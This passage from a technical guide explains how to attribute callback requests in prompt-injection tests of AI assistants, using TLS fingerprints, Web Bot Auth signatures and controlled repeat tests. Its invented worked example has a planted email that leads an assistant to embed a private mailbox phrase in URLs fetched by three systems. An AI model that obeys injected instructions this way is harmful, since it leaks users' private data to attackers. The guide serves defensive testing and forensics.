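A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. A company gateway that decrypts employees' traffic opens its own TLS connection to the listener, so a real Chrome browser behind it will appear with the gateway's fingerprint. A match is only moderate evidence, because many programs use the same TLS library, and utls, a freely available tool, can imitate another client's Client Hello.

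### Hosted browsers and AI browsers on the user's computer

Fingerprints work best for detecting scripts that pretend to be browsers. A hosted browser, such as one rented from Browserbase, is a real browser on a company's servers that customers control over the internet. Its TLS and HTTP/2 fingerprints should agree with its user agent, so there may be no mismatch to find. If the service gives every customer the same browser, the fingerprint could show that a request came from Browserbase but not which customer sent it.

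The IP address also can't show whether a request came from the user or from an AI browser on the user's own computer. In both cases, the test server records the user's home or office address. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with a built-in agent, and Claude for Chrome is an extension that adds one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, found that six of them combined a Chrome-like user-agent string with a local or residential address.

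One task can also produce requests from both the company's servers and the user's computer. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, ran Comet and Claude for Chrome on their own computers and used Cloudflare's free tools to block AI bots. Cloudflare blocked requests from Perplexity-User and ClaudeBot, which came from the companies' servers, but the local browsers still finished every task. A tester who noticed only the Perplexity-User line would attribute the visit to Perplexity's servers and miss the requests from the user's computer.

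### How well AI agents can be told from people

Wang and colleagues compared seven agents with 56 students on a test website. Each agent made about 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or write in a forum. The researchers trained a program to identify the visitor and measured its accuracy by F1, a score that falls with missed cases and false identifications and is 1 when there are none.

| What the program used | F1, same kinds of task | F1, a task it had not seen |
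|---|---|---|
| Browser details such as screen size and fonts | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movements | Above 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser details did worst because three of the agents (Atlas, Claude and the open-source Browser Use) looked identical on the same Mac. Behaviour separated them. People moved the mouse continuously, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to its target. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut.

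*Whose Agent Are You?* reports 100% accuracy for six agents using a combination of timing, TLS, HTTP and behaviour, but an F1 of just over 0.6 after three requests. Claude and Gemini had almost the same network fingerprints, and the researchers told them apart by their use of the mouse and keyboard.

Between January and May 2026, Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents to websites with various defences against bots. By combining network data, headers and browser details, they could distinguish every agent from people and from the other agents without relying on behaviour. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. The comparison data for people came from the researchers' own machines, so it covers few of the browsers that people use to visit public websites.

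Most callbacks contain much less information than these visits. All three studies collected some of their data by running JavaScript in the visitor's browser. A tester can't do that with an image request, which also involves no typing or scrolling, so only the connection and the headers are available. Wang and colleagues also point out that their program can choose only among the agents it has learned, so it can't identify a new one.

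In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare's free tools fully stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. These tools differ from Cloudflare's paid bot detection, so the result does not show how accurate Cloudflare's figures on Perplexity were.

### How Web Bot Auth works

With Web Bot Auth, the sender attaches a cryptographic signature to each request. The sender creates the signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The method builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general standard for signing parts of a web message. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version. A signed request to a listener could look like this invented one, with the long codes shortened:

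```
GET /t/7hq2m9xk?v=heron-4471 HTTP/1.1
Host: listener.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796220451;expires=1796220751;
                 keyid="poqkLG...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0Sq...:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the website where the signer publishes its public keys. The brackets in `Signature-Input` list what the signature covers, here the listener's host name (`@authority`) and the signer's website. The signature also covers the values after the brackets. The two times, in seconds since the start of 1970, make the signature valid for five minutes from 14:07:31 UTC on 2 December 2026.

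The listener, or the tester working from saved headers, checks the request as follows:

1. Confirm that the tag is `web-bot-auth` and that the request arrived between the two times.
2. Download the signer's list of keys over HTTPS, in this case from `https://agent.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
3. Find the key that matches `keyid`.
4. Rebuild the signed text from the request as it arrived, and check the signature against that text and the key.
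5. Record the address of the key list together with the key.

Step 2 matters because the sender can write any website in `Signature-Agent`. The name is evidence only if that website publishes the right key. Checking for the key also lets a stranger choose an address for the tester's software to open, so Meunier and Major advise refusing private network addresses and very large files.

The signature in the example does not cover the path, so anyone who obtained these headers could resend them within the five minutes with a different token and phrase, and the check would still succeed. They would first have to see a signed request to the same listener, which is unlikely if the listener uses HTTPS and keeps its log private. A signer can prevent this reuse by covering the full address. The tester should read the list in the brackets before treating the signature as proof that the signer sent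 the private phrase.

Many access logs omit these headers, so the tester has to set up the listener to save them. The tester should also save the key list on the day of the test, because signers replace their keys and remove old ones. If the list is unavailable, the result is "unverified". Meunier and Major distinguish this from "invalid", which means the signature failed the check. A genuine signature can fail if a proxy rewrites the host name before the request reaches the listener.

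### Who signs requests

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists the first outside services that the company recognised as signed agents: ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own hosted browser, Browser Rendering, also signs its requests. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that do not take part.

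Web Bot Auth is still a draft. A working group of the IETF, which develops internet standards, adopted Meunier and Major's text on 1 September 2026, and the draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. The September version requires the `Signature-Agent` header, which the August version only recommended. The security company Castle published an example of OpenAI's headers that has an older form of `Signature-Agent`, without the `sig1=` label. Software written strictly for the new form could reject a genuine request from ChatGPT agent.

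### What a valid or missing signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the listed parts of the request. It doesn't identify the user, reveal the prompt or show whether the user wanted the request. A prompt injection and a user's ordinary question could therefore lead the same agent to send requests with equally valid signatures. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so the signature doesn't prove that a language model took part.

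If a hosted browser service such as Browserbase signs every request with one key, the signature identifies the service but not the customer, whose identity was the question in the Perplexity dispute. Cloudflare handles this in its own products by giving URL Scanner, which runs on Browser Rendering, a separate signature. Cloudflare says Amazon wants to let each customer of its hosted browser sign separately. That would still not identify individual users.

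Meunier and Major also allow two signatures on one request, one from the agent and one from the browser it rents. If Perplexity and Browserbase had both signed requests this way in 2025, Cloudflare could have counted Perplexity's share directly. The browser's signature would show that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

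The signature is part of the request, so it can pass through a relay unchanged. The source address would then belong to the relay, while the signature would still identify the agent using it. A tester should record both, because they can correctly point to different companies.

Some developers would prefer not to reveal the sender. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets websites separate wanted from unwanted bots without tying a request to a particular sender. A website could use it to limit traffic, but a tester couldn't learn from it whose assistant had contacted the test server.

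A missing signature proves nothing about the sender, because most web requests have none, signing is voluntary, and an agent that signs some requests may leave others unsigned. ChatGPT agent signs its requests but Atlas does not, so an unsigned request could still come from an OpenAI product.

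## A worked attribution of three requests in one log

When a request has no signature, the tester can still identify its sender by repeating the test under controlled conditions. The company, the log and all the results in the following example are invented.

A company is testing its own assistant with a test account whose mailbox contains the made-up phrase `maple-2096`. The assistant has a web client (the chat page in the user's browser), an image proxy, a browsing service, and a Slack app that posts its answers in Slack channels. The image proxy and the browsing service run on the same cloud network. Like an outsider, the testers have to rely on only the listener's log and their own computers.

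The tester plants an email containing a prompt injection, which tells the assistant to add the phrase to an address on the listener. In the web client, the tester then asks for a summary of the mailbox and asks the assistant to share it in a Slack test channel. The answer starts to appear at 10:12:30, and the Slack app posts it at 10:12:38. The listener records three requests for `/t/k3vd81.png?v=maple-2096`:

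```
Time      Source address  User agent
10:12:31  198.51.100.23   Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) ...
                          Chrome/150.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
10:12:39  192.0.2.88      Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0
10:13:12  203.0.113.45    Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) ...
                          Chrome/150.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
```

The address 198.51.100.23 belongs to the cloud network, and 203.0.113.45 belongs to the tester's office. The phrase shows that data left the mailbox, but it can't show which component sent which request because all three requests contain it.

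### Possible senders of each request

The cloud request could have come from the image proxy when the web client displayed the answer, or from the browsing service when the assistant opened the address. It could also have come from the tester's browser, if its traffic passed through a gateway on a cloud network.

Slack probably sent the Slackbot request to preview the Slack app's message. But a colleague might have pasted the address into another channel, or one of the assistant's own components might have sent the request using Slack's user agent.

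The office request has the most possible senders. The web client might have loaded the image directly instead of through the proxy, or someone in the office might have opened the link. Security software on the laptop or a gateway on the office network might also have requested the address to check whether it was safe.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) describes a method he developed to help intelligence analysts choose between competing explanations like these. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he advises listing the explanations with colleagues before judging any of them, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. He also warns against rejecting an explanation just because nothing supports it yet. For example, a program that copied Slack's user agent well would leave no obvious sign of the copying, so this explanation stays on the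 list until a test contradicts it.

### A fresh address and separate tokens

Ten minutes later, the tester repeated the test with the same address, and only the office request appeared. Caching could explain the two missing requests even if neither leak had been fixed, because Slack stores responses for about 30 minutes and the browsing service might also have kept a copy. The tester tried again, changing only the token, and all three requests appeared.

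The tester next replaced the single planted address with three, each with its own token. The planted email told the assistant to display one as an image, open one as a page and include one in the Slack message. The results were:

- The cloud network requested only the address for the page.
- Slackbot requested only the address for the Slack message.
- The office requested only the address for the image.

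The web client showed a broken image, so the image proxy had probably refused to load it. This made the browsing service the most likely sender of the cloud request. But the assistant might have mixed up the addresses and briefly displayed the page address as an image. SearchLeak showed that a browser can request an image before the finished answer hides it.

Planting three addresses instead of one might change how the assistant behaves, so the tester ran the new version five times as a baseline and compared later runs with that baseline rather than with the original log. All three requests arrived in all five baseline runs.

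### Changing one thing at a time

Each of the next tests differed from the baseline in only one way. If the tester had changed the network and turned off previews in the same run, either change could have explained a missing request.

1. **Client closed early.** The tester closed the web client after it accepted the question but before any of the answer appeared.
2. **Another network.** The tester connected the laptop to a phone's mobile internet, from a different provider than the office's.
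3. **Previews off.** The Slack app set both of Slack's preview settings to false.
4. **No assistant.** The tester created three new addresses and gave none of them to the assistant. They put one in an email in the test mailbox without asking the assistant anything, posted another in Slack by hand, and opened an ordinary web page showing the last one as plain text.

The control without the assistant shows which requests happen anyway. A browser does not load an address that a page shows as plain text, so a request for that address would have to come from something else that read the page.

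Casey (2025), in teaching slides on digital evidence, recommends predicting what each explanation would produce before looking for further evidence. Writing the predictions down prevents the tester from adjusting an explanation to fit the result. In the table, "yes" means the explanation predicts that the request will arrive. The tester ran each test five times, with new tokens each time. Nobody opened or shared the addresses except where the control required it.

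| Request | Explanation | Client closed early | Another network | Previews off | No assistant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Image proxy | No | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Cloud | Browsing service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Survives |
| Cloud | Tester's browser through a cloud gateway | No | Yes, from the phone's network | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Cloud | *Observed* | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5, same cloud network | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | |
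| Slackbot | Slack previewing the app's message | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for the link posted by hand | Survives |
| Slackbot | Slack previewing a colleague's message | No | No | No | Yes, for the link posted by hand | Rejected |
| Slackbot | Assistant component using Slack's name | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Slackbot | *Observed* | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | |
| Office | Web client loading the image directly | No | Yes, from the phone's network | Yes | No | Rejected |
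| Office | Someone opening the link | No | No | No | No | Rejected |
| Office | Security software on the laptop | No | Yes, from the phone's network | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| Office | Office gateway | No | No | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| Office | *Observed* | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | |

The repeats rule out a colleague pasting the link, or someone in the office opening it, only if they reproduced the original events. A colleague could have pasted the first address even though nobody pasted the later ones. The tester therefore searched Slack for the original token and found it only in the app's message. The tester also asked everyone in the office whether they had opened the link, but their answers are weaker evidence.

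### Which results separate the explanations

Some of the tests help attribute only one of the requests. Turning off previews doesn't help identify which component sent the cloud request, because that request would still arrive under all three explanations. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

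Closing the client early does separate the image proxy from the browsing service, because we would expect opposite results depending on which one sent the request. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter on finding faults in large computer systems, describes the ideal test as one whose result rules out one group of explanations and supports another.

In one of the five runs with the client closed, neither the cloud request nor the Slackbot request arrived. The Slack message contained an ordinary summary, so the assistant had apparently ignored the planted email in that run. One missing request is therefore only weak evidence against the browsing service being the source.

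As with ShadowLeak, a missing request proves little if the request often fails to arrive. Kettle found a flaw at Yahoo that a single scan had only a 30% chance of detecting, because Yahoo shared incoming requests among three servers and only one was vulnerable. Five independent scans would all miss it about 17% of the time. The Slackbot request arrived in every baseline run, so its absence from all five runs with previews off is much better evidence that turning previews off stopped it.

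A change can also have unintended effects. Google gives the example of a firewall that accepts connections only from the application server's address, so an engineer who tests the database from their own desk may think it is down. In the assistant test, changing networks could have triggered a login check and cut off access to the mailbox. The tester confirmed that the answers on the phone's network still contained the planted addresses, so the missing office requests had another cause.

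Old tests can also interfere with new ones. If the tester later opened a conversation from a run made with the client closed, its answer would be displayed for the first time, which could trigger a late request. The tester could use the token to match that request to its run. The tester also alternated baseline runs with changed ones, so that a product update during the afternoon would not affect only one group.

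### Requests from the tester's own side

The office request came from the company's web gateway. In the control, a request for the address shown on the ordinary web page came from the office about 40 seconds after the tester opened the page, although the assistant had never received that address. The company's IT staff confirmed that the gateway decrypts web traffic and checks unfamiliar addresses in the pages that employees open. After they exempted the listener from these checks, five more baseline runs produced the other two requests but not the office request.

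The image proxy refused to load the image, but the gateway found the image's address in the answer and leaked the phrase to the listener. An attacker's server would have received it too. Blaming the web client in a report would send the client's developers looking for a fault in the image display, when the IT staff needed to change the gateway's settings.

The callbacks that Kettle received from BT, his own internet provider, are a real case of interference from the tester's side. He first assumed that the unrelated companies he was testing used the same cloud firewall, until several clues pointed to BT:

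- Reverse DNS gave the addresses names under `bt.net`.
- Responses arrived in 50 milliseconds, suspiciously fast for a request that was supposed to travel from England to Russia, on to a listener in Ireland, and back through Russia.
- A TCP traceroute, which shows the stages a connection passes through, revealed that BT was ending his connections to the Russian server itself.

Kettle got the same result at home as in the office and wondered whether someone was targeting him personally, but he ruled that out when friends reproduced it. Repeating an office test at home doesn't necessarily rule out interference by a provider, since the same company may serve both, so the phone in the invented test used a different provider.

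BT did not interfere with HTTPS connections. The tester's listener used HTTPS, so a provider that could not decrypt the traffic would not have seen the token or the phrase and could not have requested the full address. The office gateway could request it because the company had set up its laptops to trust the gateway to decrypt their traffic.

### How much each piece of evidence adds

A likelihood ratio can show why closing the client was more useful than reading the user agent. It compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two explanations. NIST quotes a European forensic guideline that uses it to measure how strongly findings support one proposition over another. The ratio does not give the probability that either explanation is true. For that, the tester also needs the odds before seeing the evidence:

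```
odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio
```

Take the browsing service and the image proxy as the two possible senders of the cloud request. Suppose the tester starts with even odds, 1 to 1, and uses these illustrative probabilities:

| Evidence | If the browsing service sent it | If the image proxy sent it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome user agent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 |
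| Request arrives with the client closed | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.9 ÷ 0.03 = 30 |

The user agent changes the odds from 1:1 to 1.6:1, which raises the probability that the browsing service sent the request from 50% to about 62%. The increase is small because either server could send a Chrome user agent. If both were equally likely to send one, the odds would stay at 1:1.

If a request then arrives with the client closed, the odds become 1.6 × 30 = 48 to 1, a probability of about 98%. The image proxy normally sends requests only when a client displays the answer, so a request from it in this test would be unusual. The 0.03 allows for mistakes, such as leaving the conversation open in another tab.

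If no request had arrived, the test would have counted against the browsing service. That outcome had a probability of 0.1 if the browsing service was responsible and 0.97 if the image proxy was. The ratio of about 0.1 would have lowered the probability that the browsing service was responsible from 62% to about 14%.

The result depends heavily on the estimated 0.03 chance of a mistake. If that chance were 0.3, the ratio would fall from 30 to 3 and the final probability from 98% to about 83%. The tester can support the lower estimate by signing the test account out of every other device and checking the laptop's network record.

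The tester shouldn't multiply the ratios from all five runs as if they were independent, because a forgotten tab on another computer could have affected every run. Multiplying them would give a combined ratio of more than 80,000 for four requests and one miss. The calculation also compares only two explanations, so it can't show that the browsing service is more likely than a component the tester never thought of.

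### The finding

Terms such as "high confidence" should mean the same thing in every finding. AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha propose a standard certainty scale for this purpose in *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*. The company in the example uses a simpler rule. Confidence is high if an explanation fits every result and the request stopped when someone disabled the suspected cause. It is moderate if the explanation fits every result but nobody has tried disabling the suspected cause.

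The cloud request therefore gets only moderate confidence, even though the calculation gave 98%. Nobody had turned off the browsing service, and another server on the same cloud network might check links before the assistant posts them.

The company's finding reads as follows:

The assistant followed instructions in a planted email and put a private phrase from the test mailbox into a web address. Three systems then sent the phrase to the listener. The assistant's developers need to prevent it from writing such addresses, and the owners of the three systems, listed below, need to restrict the requests.

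| | Cloud request | Slackbot request | Office request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | Browsing service | Slack's preview bot | Office security gateway |
| Trigger | Assistant opening the address | Slack app posting the link | Web client receiving the answer |
| Exposed party | Mailbox owner, through the phrase | Mailbox owner, through the phrase | Mailbox owner, through the phrase, and the office, through its IP address |
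| Responsible owner | Browsing service team | Slack app team, which can turn off previews | Company IT staff |
| Confidence | Moderate | High | High |
| Remaining alternative | A link checker on the same cloud network | A colleague pasted the original address and later deleted the message | Someone in the office opened the original link, in addition to the gateway's checks |

The browsing service team can test the remaining alternative explanation for the cloud request by searching its server records for a request with the token `k3vd81` at 10:12:31. If the records are complete and contain no such request, the tester should withdraw that part of the finding and look for a link checker.
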